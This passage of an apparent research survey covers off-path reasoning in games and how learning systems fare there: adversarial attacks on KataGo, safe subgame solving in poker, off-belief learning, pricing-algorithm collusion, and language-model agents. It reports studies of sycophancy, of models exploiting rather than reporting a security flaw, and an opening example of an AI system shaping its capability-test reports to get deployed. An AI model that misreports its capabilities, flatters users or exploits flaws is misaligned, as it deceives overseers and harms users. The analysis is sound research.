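The analyst can also restrict players' beliefs without choosing an innermost policy or a full hierarchy of beliefs. According to *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, Nash equilibrium requires a common prior, and dropping it leads to rationalizability. *Rationalization and Incomplete Information* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2003) extends rationalizability to games with several moves and incomplete information. The analyst specifies restrictions, called Δ, on what players believe about the unknown facts and each other's strategies, and assumes that all players know these restrictions. She then deletes every strategy that no permitted belief would make optimal, and repeats this with beliefs limited to the strategies that remain. In one-shot games, the surviving outcomes are exactly those that can occur in some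 Bayesian equilibrium consistent with Δ.

In the capability test that the system has in mind, an unrestricted system may believe that the human considers its reports uninformative and will deploy it after any of them. Every reporting policy is then optimal, so the method excludes none. Suppose we add the restriction that the human never treats a low report as bad news, so that after one she puts the chance of high capability at 10% or less. Deploying is then worth at least 0.4 to her, so she deploys. Reporting low is now always optimal for the system, and is the only optimal policy if the system thinks she might refuse after a high report. This restriction is weaker than assuming that she expects the truth, but it leads to nearly the same prediction.

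However, the method doesn't cover the whole evaluation. In *Interactive epistemology in games with payoff uncertainty*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi study games with partly unknown payoffs, whereas here the human and the system disagree about what the human can see. One still has to work out the real human's response separately.

Unlike recursive best response, rationalizability can determine what players conclude from a surprising move. Battigalli (2003), in *Rationalizability in infinite, dynamic games with incomplete information*, distinguishes two versions. Weak rationalizability assumes only that at the start everyone is certain of everyone's rationality, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on. The strong version adds forward induction. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin explain that this makes players attribute to each other the highest degree of strategic sophistication that fits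 the moves they have seen, which may require changing their minds about an opponent's payoffs.

For example, suppose player 1 knows whether checks raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 or do nothing, but player 2 doesn't. If checks do nothing, delegating brings him 2 whatever she does, so he should keep the job. If checks work, delegating is rational as long as he expects her to check. When he delegates, the strong version requires her to conclude that checks work, however unlikely she thought this before. She therefore checks, so he delegates whenever checks work. Under the weak version, she may instead conclude that he made a mistake, and skip the check. The strong version also allows her to skip it if the restrictions make her certain, whatever happens, that checks do nothing, because she then has no rational explanation for his move.

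Rationalizability has an established form for one-shot games with incomplete information, but *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (2023) points out that it has no established form for games with several stages. The paper uses Battigalli and Siniscalchi's version because it gives the tightest possible bounds on what can happen in equilibrium. An analyst who knows little about the players' beliefs may only be able to get bounds.

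Recursive best response resembles "level-k" reasoning, in which a level-0 player follows some assumed rule, a level-1 player responds optimally to level 0, and so on. Liu (2024) derives closely related models, including one for games with several moves, from Battigalli and Siniscalchi's approach by restricting what players at each level believe. Assuming a starting point, such as the level-0 rule, is therefore one of many possible restrictions on beliefs, and an analyst can compare it with weaker ones.

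The choice matters more when players move in turn. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) compares strong rationalizability with a form of level-k reasoning in which players initially consider all their opponents' strategies equally likely. Unlike in one-shot games, the two predict unrelated outcomes in games with several moves, because the assumption about level 0 also affects what players believe after seeing a move.

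## Game-playing and pricing programs away from familiar play

Many trained programs get no explicit model of the other players. They learn by playing, often against copies of themselves, so they get a lot of practice in the positions their own play produces and very little in others. Such a program can play extremely well in familiar positions but poorly as soon as another player steers the game into unfamiliar ones.

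This can happen because the program has seen too few unusual positions, which more experience would fix, or because its model is of the wrong class and would go wrong even with unlimited data.

### Leading a Go program astray

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. Both see every move, so every position starts a subgame. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo looks ahead using a search procedure guided by a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program learned by playing against itself.

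The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then losing all of it. This adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched program when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It won 72% of games against the original program searching ten million positions per move, although both adversaries lose to amateurs.

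Even a Nash equilibrium strategy can include blunders, but only in positions that an opponent can't profit by reaching. A weak player can beat KataGo by steering the game into positions where it blunders, so KataGo's strategy isn't close to an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play do converge to an equilibrium.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions, and the retrained version defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against this version. They also tried a more thorough defence consisting of nine rounds of training an adversary to find a weakness and then training KataGo to counter it.

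| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The adversary that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. All the adversaries in the table use rings, whose shapes differ in ways that hardly matter to a human defender. Another adversary found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.

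The original failure looks like a lack of data, since practice against a known attack worked. The failures against new rings are harder to classify, because KataGo had already seen many rings, but what it learned about some didn't carry over to others. To test whether the type of neural network was the cause, Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level program on a different type, a vision transformer, and it also lost to ring attacks. They suspect the cause is self-play. A program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging whether stones are safe that works in the positions self-play produces but not in others. If so, the problem is still a lack of data, but adding examples of known attacks doesn't solve it.

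### Solving the rest of a poker hand

Unlike a Go program, a poker program has to take into account how the current position arose, because the opponent's earlier bets are evidence about his hidden cards. Poker is also too large to solve completely, so programs compute a rough plan for the whole game in advance, then work out the later part of a hand in detail when they reach it. Researchers call this second step subgame solving, although such a "subgame" starts from all the positions that fit what both players have seen, not from a single known node.

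*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains the difficulty with a two-player zero-sum game. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. He can sell it, which is worth 0.5 to him after heads and −0.5 after tails, or play on. If he plays on, player 2 can guess how the coin landed or forfeit. Player 1 loses 1 if she guesses correctly and wins 1 otherwise.

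Suppose the rough plan has player 1 play on with probability 3/4 after heads and 1/2 after tails. Player 2 then guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. When he plays on, she tries to improve on her part of the plan:

1. She assumes that he has followed the plan so far. By Bayes' rule, the coin then shows heads with probability 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6.
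2. Given that belief, her best choice is always to guess heads.
3. If he foresees this, he sells after heads and plays on only after tails. He gets 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, or 0.75 on average.

He could average at most 0.5 against the original plan, so her improvement has made things worse. Her reasoning in the second step is correct, but it depends on a belief about his past play that he can make false without her noticing.

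Safe subgame solving removes that assumption. In the simplest version, called resolving, she adds an imaginary decision for player 1 at the start of the subgame. He can enter it or take the most he could have got there against her original plan, which is 0 after heads and 0.5 after tails. She then solves this enlarged game. If her new strategy gave him more than the alternative after either heads or tails, he would enter in that case and she would do worse, so the solution can't leave her worse off than the original plan, however he has played.

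But re-solving may not improve on the original plan either, because that plan, including its pointless forfeits, is itself a solution of the enlarged game. A stricter version, max-margin solving, maximizes the smallest improvement over the original plan. Brown and Sandholm's own addition, reach solving, also takes account of what the opponent gave up by playing on. He could have sold the coin for 0.5 after heads, so she can safely let him win more by playing on with heads and concentrate on tails.

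| Player 2's strategy | Guesses heads | Guesses tails | Forfeits | Most player 1 can average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Naive solution | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Max-margin | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0.375 |
| Max-margin with reach | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Best possible | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0 |

The best strategy depends on the price of the coin, so no method that uses only the guessing stage can find it. If the sale were worth 0.5 after tails and −0.5 after heads, she should guess heads 75% of the time.

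The naive method is also risky in poker. For each strategy in a simplified form of Texas hold'em, Brown and Sandholm measured how many thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) a perfect opponent could win per hand. With a crude starting plan, the naive method cut this loss from 284 to 66, while the safe methods cut it only to between 134 and 180. With a much better starting plan, the safe methods cut the loss from 41 to about 20, but the naive method raised it to 397.

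Subgame solving also helps when an opponent makes a bet that isn't in the program's plan. Earlier programs treated it as the nearest bet in their plan, and in one test this let a perfect opponent win 1.465 big blinds per hand. Adding the new bet to the tree and solving what followed reduced this to 0.119. This works because the rules of poker determine what any bet leads to. A player who discovers an unknown move usually can't rely on such rules. Libratus, a program that used these techniques, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017.

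The enlarged game has an off-path problem of its own. It usually has infinitely many Nash equilibria, and if the imaginary player 1 never enters the subgame, player 2 can plan almost anything there, although the real player 1 may well be in it. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, solve this by adding trembles only at the imaginary decision. Player 1 then enters with at least a tiny probability, so forfeiting is never optimal. They set the trembles' relative sizes according to how often the original plan reaches each position. In tests on three small games, this sometimes more than halved what a perfect opponent could win, and the solution stayed safe. In some games, though, the best way to continue isn't an equilibrium of the enlarged game, so no choice of trembles can find it.

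The naive method's model class is too narrow because it allows only one account of the opponent's past play, and more practice with the same plan wouldn't reveal that he can depart from that plan. Safe solving finds a strategy that doesn't rely on this belief, though it leaves the belief uncorrected. A safe strategy only has to be no worse than the original plan. It needn't be optimal under every explanation of past play, as a choice in Milchtaich's agnostic equilibrium must be.

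### Cooperating with strangers

Partners with the same goal also have to interpret each other's moves. Programs that learn together often develop private conventions, which fail with anyone who doesn't share them.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this with a small game in *Off-Belief Learning*. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is or decline to guess for a payoff of 0.5. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light that Bob sees, give up 5 to remove a barrier so that he can see the animal, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Programs trained together learn to use the light and earn 10. But in some training runs the light means "cat" and in others "dog", so programs from different runs, when paired, earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 otherwise.

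Off-belief learning fixes in advance how an agent interprets earlier moves. It starts with some policy π₀, for example choosing at random, and computes a new policy π₁. After an agent has observed h, the value of action a is

Q(h, a) = Σ P(x | h, π₀) V(x, a, π₁).

The sum runs over all situations x that fit h. P is the probability of x if everyone has followed π₀ so far, and V is the average payoff if the agent now takes a and everyone follows π₁ afterwards. The agent treats past moves as random but expects sensible play from now on. It mostly chooses the action with the highest value, with a little randomness to break ties. Since π₀ determines all the beliefs, π₁ can be worked out backwards from the last move, and every training run should arrive at the same π₁.

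In the example, Bob learns nothing from the light because Alice might have switched it on at random, so he declines to guess and they get 0.5. Alice foresees this and removes the barrier, which brings 10 − 5 = 5, rather than ending the game for 1. This works with any partner trained the same way. In level-k reasoning, by contrast, Alice expects Bob's future moves to be random as well, so she ends the game for 1.

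This Bob resembles a fully cursed player, because he ignores what his partner's choice of move reveals. He does worse as a result when partners do share a convention. Repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀, so that agents interpret past moves as those of a level-1 player, and then continuing to higher levels can recover part of this loss. Hu and colleagues prove that if this process reaches a policy that reproduces itself, that policy is approximately subgame perfect. The individual levels need not be equilibria.

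They tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. The maximum score is 25.

| Training method | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With a program that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier self-play program | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Self-play without arbitrary labels | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
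| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

The self-play programs lack data on partners who learned elsewhere, and more self-play can't supply it. Off-belief learning doesn't need such data because it assumes an interpretation of the partner's moves instead of learning one. A random π₀ also gives every move positive probability, as trembles do, so no history is impossible. But some situations are still rare, which is why the higher levels began to differ between training runs in the cat-and-dog game. Unlike people, the method also can't adapt to a partner during a game.

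### Pricing programs and their punishments

When the other player is a competitor who is also learning, each program faces a moving target. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms that repeatedly set prices for similar products. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values. The current state s consists of both firms' last prices, and with 15 possible prices there are 225 states. After charging x in state s and ending up in state s′, the program updates

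Q(s, x) ← 0.85 Q(s, x) + 0.15 [profit + 0.95 max Q(s′, x′)],

where the maximum is over its next price x′. This would be a sound way to learn if x always led from s to the same s′ with the same probability. A rival who is also learning keeps changing those probabilities, and the table has no way to represent that. The program's model is therefore misspecified while both firms learn. Once they stop, the rival really does follow a fixed rule based on the last two prices, so the table could represent it correctly. Any errors that remain then come from missing or outdated data.

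The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, the rival cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price. They interpreted this as a punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. They found that about half of the pairs were in a Nash equilibrium along the path of play, but that pairs were rarely in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

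In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the simulation with 1,024 pairs of programs and then froze the programs. Prices were on average two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Undercutting for one period and then returning to the old rule lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. But the best possible plan against the rival's fixed rule, which can be calculated exactly, earned on average 17.5% more than the program's own rule. Both programs were already playing optimally in only one pair.

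These results show that for most of these pairs, the punishments aren't optimal once triggered. If no single price change raises a firm's profit on the path but a longer plan does, then some single change must raise its profit at a state off the path. After an undercut, at least one firm could therefore do better than follow its own rule. In those pairs, the high prices aren't a subgame perfect equilibrium. They aren't a Nash equilibrium either, because the longer plan would be profitable from the start.

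Other tests also suggest that the programs aren't carrying out a deliberate punishment. In 960 pairs, one program cut its price even after the other had raised its own, although a punishment rule could do that too. When the opponent was set to cooperate until the first undercut and then charge the competitive price forever, 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs, the markup over the competitive price fell by 80%.

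The main cause seems to be missing data. As experiments become rarer, the programs stop visiting most states, so many entries in their tables rest on little or no experience. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishment rules by hand that fit into tables of the same size and worked as intended, so the tables themselves aren't the obstacle. In a 2024 study by John Asker and colleagues, short-sighted programs that also learned what other prices would have earned them ended up at the competitive level. Longer training helps only partly, since in five pairs that trained until their rules had stopped changing, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

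*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) reads the evidence differently, describing the learned rules as an implicit penal code, with a path of high prices and a punishment path for each firm that leaves it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that such a code is possible for Q-learning firms. Permanent punishment can be subgame perfect if firms care enough about the future, while charging a high price whatever the rival does generally isn't even a Nash equilibrium. But the exact calculation of best plans suggests that most of these programs didn't learn such a code. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider the outcome closer to a self-confirming equilibrium.

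Newer algorithms learn faster, but they do not always learn to punish a rival's price cuts. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used neural networks that can set any price within a range and apply what they learn about one price to similar ones. They reached stable high prices in about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. With hourly prices, that is about six years instead of more than a century. A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, and when it was profitable, the gain was usually only hundredths of a percent. But these tests covered only a single undercut, and the Q-learning programs mostly passed such tests too. Frick also tried another algorithm, which reached even higher profits in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices regardless of what its rival did.

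Pricing programs can harm customers even without a credible threat of punishment. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by almost a third where two nearby competitors had both adopted pricing algorithms, but not significantly where only one had. Such data show the prices firms charged, but not how they would have responded to a deviation that never happened.

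### Computing refined equilibria from simulations

One can also compute good responses off the path rather than rely on programs to learn them. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, adapt counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker. The method plays a game against itself many times and shifts towards actions that would have done better. Their version does this at every information set, including those that play doesn't reach. After each round it also updates the beliefs, using Bayes' rule on the path and, off the path, giving equal probability to the nodes that the current strategies make most plausible.

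The method provably converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In about 2,000 test games that were not zero-sum, the most a player could gain by changing one action averaged about 0.01, with payoffs of around 10.

The test games came from simulations. When a game is too complicated to write down, researchers can build a smaller tree from simulated play, solve it, train a program to beat the solution, add the program's new moves to the tree and repeat. Konicki and colleagues compared solving the tree at each step with their method and with ordinary Nash equilibrium. In a card game with many hidden moves, their method mostly led to better models of the full game. In a bargaining game there was no clear difference, perhaps because its players were less uncertain about where they were in the tree.

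The method assumes equal probabilities off the path rather than learning them from the simulations. In the delegation game with a hidden easy job, suppose player 1 keeps everything and the method counts both kinds of delegation as equally plausible. Player 2 then believes that an unexpected job is hard with probability 0.5, below the 0.625 she needs to check, so (Keep, Skip) survives. Simulating more play of (Keep, Skip) wouldn't change her belief. If the simulated tree leaves out a move, the method finds sensible responses to the other moves but not to that one.

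## Language-model agents with wrong models of their situation

Unlike a Go or pricing program, which learns a single game, a language model can enter a game it has never played, because a prompt can give it the rules, its role and its goal. It then has to predict what its actions will lead to and what the other players will do, and it can get either wrong. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that some familiar faults of language models are rational responses to wrong models of the world. They use Berk-Nash rationalizability, Esponda and Pouzo's method for finding the actions a learner could keep returning to.

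### An agent that treats honesty and agreement as opposites

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In Xu and colleagues' model, an agent repeatedly meets a user with a false belief and either agrees with the user or corrects them. The user then approves or doesn't, and the agent wants approval. Let a be the true chance of approval after agreement and c the true chance after a correction. The agent assumes that these two chances add up to 1, so if agreement wins approval with probability θ, a correction wins it with probability 1 − θ. It therefore can't represent users who usually approve of both responses, or of neither.

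If the agent agrees in a share s of the rounds, the value that best fits its data is

θ = s a + (1 − s)(1 − c).

It prefers to agree if θ is above 0.5 and to correct if θ is below 0.5. These are some examples:

| Approval after agreement | Approval after correction | Agent with the wrong model | Agent who knows both chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 80% | 20% | Agrees | Agrees |
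| 60% | 90% | Can settle on either | Corrects |
| 20% | 40% | Keeps switching | Corrects |

The threshold is 0.5 because the agent treats success with one action as evidence that the other would fail. In the third row, an agent that always agrees wins approval 60% of the time, concludes that corrections would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. In the fourth row, an agent that always agrees wins approval 20% of the time, concludes that corrections would win approval 80% of the time, and switches. Corrections then win approval only 40% of the time, so it expects 60% from agreeing and switches back. Honesty is therefore the only stable behaviour if c is above 0.5 and a is below 0.5. An agent that knows both chances will be honest whenever c is larger than a.

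Xu and colleagues say that the fourth case has no equilibrium, but they count only equilibria in which the agent always takes the same action. If the agent can randomize, there is a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which it agrees a quarter of the time, much like the one in which Nyarko's monopolist mixes between her two prices.

Their comparison also exaggerates the effect of misspecification, because the agent with the right model already knows the chances of winning approval by agreeing and by correcting. Suppose an agent treats these two chances as unrelated but has to learn them. If 60% of its agreements win approval and it believes that corrections would win it 50% of the time, it keeps agreeing and never discovers that corrections would win it 90% of the time. This is a self-confirming equilibrium in which the agent's model is correctly specified.

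### Six language models

Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. The simulated user said things like "I think the earth is flat, right?", and the model chose between AGREE and CORRECT. The researchers prompted the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and showed it the previous ten rounds. They tried 100 combinations of the two approval chances, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each, and measured behaviour in the final ten rounds of each run.

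The results broadly followed the theory. When users usually approved only of corrections, the median rate of agreement was near zero in all six models. When users usually approved only of agreement, the models agreed almost all the time. When users usually approved of both, runs differed widely, and when users usually approved of neither, the models switched most often.

However, a learner that treats the two chances of approval as unrelated could produce the same pattern. After ten rounds of the same action, the prompt contains no data about the other one. If the learner assumes that an untried action wins approval half the time, it stays with any action that does better than that and leaves any action that does worse. This produces the 0.5 thresholds without the wrong model. Asking the language model to predict approval could distinguish the two explanations. If it treats honesty and agreement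 as opposites, each approved agreement should lower its predicted chance of approval for a correction.

The second experiment tested deception. The model could report a security flaw for a reward of 10, or exploit it for 100 if it wasn't caught and −100 if it was. Exploiting is the better choice if the chance of getting caught is below 0.45. In theory, an agent that rules out any chance of 0.45 or higher will always exploit the flaw, and one that rules out any chance of 0.45 or lower will always report it, whatever results it sees. Models with an "overconfident" prompt kept exploiting the flaw almost every time, even when they were always caught. Models with a "pessimistic" prompt almost never exploited it, even when they couldn't be caught. A third prompt told the model to estimate the risk from its results but keep the estimate between 0.1 and 0.6. With this prompt, exploitation became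 rarer as the risk rose but often continued above 0.45.

The prompts specified these beliefs. The overconfident prompt stated that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", while the pessimistic one also made safety the model's highest priority. The experiment therefore shows that language models act on beliefs they are given, but not that they hold such beliefs otherwise. Xu and colleagues recommend building agents that can't form dangerously optimistic beliefs. This has a drawback when the risky option is to trust a partner, because with the same payoffs a pessimistic agent would never delegate, however reliable the partner was.

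In both experiments, a single agent repeats a one-step choice, and fixed probabilities determine the results. No other player forms beliefs about the agent, and there are no later moves to plan for. The experiments therefore don't test whether language models behave sensibly in games with several moves.

### Reasoning backwards

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two copies of a model chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. The first attack ended the game. Each side did best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by staying peaceful while the other attacked, and both preferred lasting peace to a mutual attack. If everyone knows which period is last, backward induction predicts an attack in the first period, just as it predicts an immediate stop in the centipede game.

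GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games per condition. When they knew that the game had ten periods, all 80 games ended in an attack, compared with 65% when they didn't know the length. Their written reasoning included explicit backward induction. But the attack came after an average of 1.7 peaceful periods, so they didn't always follow the argument to its conclusion. Waiting can be rational for a player who expects the other to wait too, so the delay may reflect beliefs about the opponent rather than a failure to look ahead.

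Since this argument is in many textbooks, a model could also repeat it without working it out. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem in *GENSTRAT* by generating new card games with hidden cards and several rounds of betting and other moves. They solved 27 of their 50 games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five strongest broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a move that was optimal against the equilibrium opponent in 99.1% of its decisions. Whether an early move is optimal depends on the play that follows, so the best current models seem to look ahead well in games of this size.

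The models don't necessarily play equilibrium strategies. Equilibrium play in such games often requires randomising, which the models rarely did, and an opponent could exploit a fixed habit. Shadarevian and colleagues estimated that the opponent would gain little, about 0.06 chips per deal against the top models, but their calculation changed one part of a model's play at a time and kept the rest at equilibrium.

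The same study separates skill at the game from knowledge of the opponent. Language models wrote complete strategies as programs, and other models played against these programs with or without seeing them. On five solved games, a score of 0 is the worst possible response to the program and 1 the best:

| Model | Program disclosed | Program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
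| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores above 1 are due to sampling error. The two stronger models responded almost perfectly when they knew the opponent's strategy, so most of what they lost against hidden programs came from not knowing it. Llama did no better when it could see the program.

### Learning from other players' moves

In bargaining, a refusal can reveal what the other side knows. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), language models negotiated over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. In the paper's benchmark equilibrium, if the seller makes the first offer, a buyer with high demand accepts and one with low demand makes a counteroffer, so the seller learns the demand from the response. Agreement in this equilibrium takes 1.25 rounds on average.

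Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average. The strongest, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, took 3.25. After accounting for losses from delay, the models kept 66% of the possible gains, compared with 96% in equilibrium. The weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest never did. Refusing an acceptable offer can be the best response if the other side is likely to concede later, so the delay alone doesn't show that the models failed to learn from offers.

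*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measures beliefs more directly, using probes, simple statistical models that extract information from a language model's internal activity. The study covered Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one game, the opponent was one of two types with different habits. Early on, changes in the language models' internal estimates tracked Bayesian updates fairly well. By round 10, the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models were updating too little.

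The models also made poor use of what they had inferred. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to the belief that the probe decoded. The models' stated beliefs were usually less accurate than the decoded ones. Adding the decoded beliefs to the prompt changed the models' choices but didn't consistently improve their payoffs.

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) asked Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo to state their beliefs at every decision in five small games with hidden information. Compared with the correct beliefs for an equilibrium opponent, the models misplaced 25% to 29% of the probability. A player who never updated the starting probabilities would have misplaced 17% to 23%. The models' actions were a best response to their own stated beliefs only slightly more often than random actions would have been.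 But the prompt for beliefs described the opponent as unexploitable, while the prompt for actions didn't describe the opponent, which may explain part of the mismatch.

These models are much weaker than the best current ones, so the same failures may not occur in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable. GENSTRAT can't settle whether they do, because each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier matches. In longer interactions, an opponent would have more chances to reveal information that the models could then lose track of.

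Language models also appear to react to signals with no agreed meaning. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), agents could send each other numbers before playing simple games, and receivers' choices depended statistically on the numbers. The paper doesn't treat this dependence as proof of a shared code.

### Plans and surprises

A language model that chooses move by move has no plan to follow unless one is in its instructions, its notes or the record of play. In Chupilkin's experiment, each agent saw its own earlier reasoning every period. Letting some agents also exchange non-binding messages reduced the share of games that ended in an attack from 65% to 42.5%. The remaining attacks were more often one-sided, as would be expected if some agents broke promises, though one-sided attacks can also have other causes. A more direct test would compare a strategy that a model writes in advance,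 like the programs in GENSTRAT, with the moves it makes during play.

To test a model's moves off the path, researchers must put it in positions that normal play doesn't reach. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) does this for centipede games by measuring a model's probability of stopping at each of the six decision points. Subgame perfect play would end the game at the first. Kingston and colleagues begin some poker hands with scripted moves that equilibrium players almost never make, then compare the model's choices with an equilibrium strategy to which they add small trembles. But an ordinary equilibrium strategy needn't be optimal in such positions, so a model that differs from it may be making the better choice. For a sound test, researchers would need to use a refined equilibrium as the standard and also ask the model how it explains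 the surprising move.

### Whether capable agents must have a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a version of the claim that sufficiently capable agents can't have badly wrong models. They show that an agent that continues to choose well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of how that environment produces its data, however the agent was trained.

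An agent's choices under different changes reveal what it believes. Suppose half of all jobs contain a fault and a check repairs four out of five faults, so checking raises the chance of success by 0.4. Player 2 learns that someone has already removed the faults from a share m of the jobs, but not which jobs. A check is then worth 4 × 0.4(1 − m) to her and costs 1, so she should check as long as m is at most 0.375. If she stops checking exactly when m passes 0.375, her choices imply the correct effect of checking on success. With enough such changes, an observer could reconstruct the rest of the causal model.

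*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that if an agent can pursue many goals over several steps, an observer can approximately reconstruct its environment from its choices alone. An agent that cares only about the immediate result doesn't need to know how its actions change the situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and can't see everything, and shows that it holds for less general agents.

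These theorems don't guarantee that any particular agent has the right model, because they apply only to agents that adapt well. An agent can perform well in familiar conditions without adapting well. The probes in Sobotka and colleagues' study show that an agent can also have the information without using it.

Other players add a difficulty because they may also respond to a change. If checks become cheaper, player 2 may check more often, but only if she knows about the change and believes that checks work. A causal model that treats her behaviour as a fixed mechanism doesn't capture this. To adapt well to such changes, player 1 also has to predict how player 2's beliefs will change.

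### Copies with the same blind spots

Many language-model agents are copies of one model, which can make them good at predicting each other but bad at noticing errors they share. Suppose players 1 and 2 are copies that both wrongly think checks are useless. Player 1 correctly predicts that player 2 would skip the check, so he keeps the job, and nothing surprises either of them. If only player 2 had this false belief and player 1 didn't know about it, the failed jobs would alert player 1.

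Shared errors can also make checks less useful than they seem. Suppose player 2 asks another copy to check her work. The copy misses half of all faults, because it would have made the same mistakes, and repairs four out of five of the rest. Checking raises the chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.7. Player 2 gets 1.8 with a check and 2 without one, so she should skip it. If she does check, player 1 gets 2.8 from delegating instead of the 3.6 he expected.

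She may not learn from her results that her model is wrong. Suppose she is certain that a check repairs four out of five faults and is unsure only how many jobs contain one. Her model then implies that at least 80% of checked jobs succeed. If only 70% do, her best-fitting estimate is that every job contains a fault. Checks then seem even more valuable to her, and always checking is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

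It is unclear how often different language models make the same errors in games. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models of similar ability chose the same move on identical prompts more often than models from the same company did. A different company's model may therefore be a less independent checker than expected. But strong models also agree when they are right, so agreement on moves doesn't measure shared error.

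Testing a model against its own copies can also be misleading, because a buyer can do well through its own skill or through the seller's weakness. When Liang and Xu's Qwen models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got 70% of the gains on average. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models, so at least part of the buyers' success came from weak selling.

### What has the partner been told?

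Even an exact copy can be unpredictable if it has different instructions. In Xu and colleagues' deception experiment, the same model almost always exploited the flaw with one prompt and almost never with another. A partner that knew which model it faced, but not which prompt, could not have predicted its choice. The system in the evaluation example made a similar mistake about another player's information when it misjudged what its evaluator could see.

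Instructions affect how agents bargain. Liang and Xu told each agent both discount factors, which accounted for 90% of the explainable variation in how the agents divided the gains. A firm can give its agent any discount factor, regardless of its own, and the other side may not know which one it chose.

Suppose two agents take turns proposing how to divide 100, with no limit on the number of rounds. In the subgame perfect equilibrium of this game, which Ariel Rubinstein found in 1982, the proposer keeps a share of

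(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

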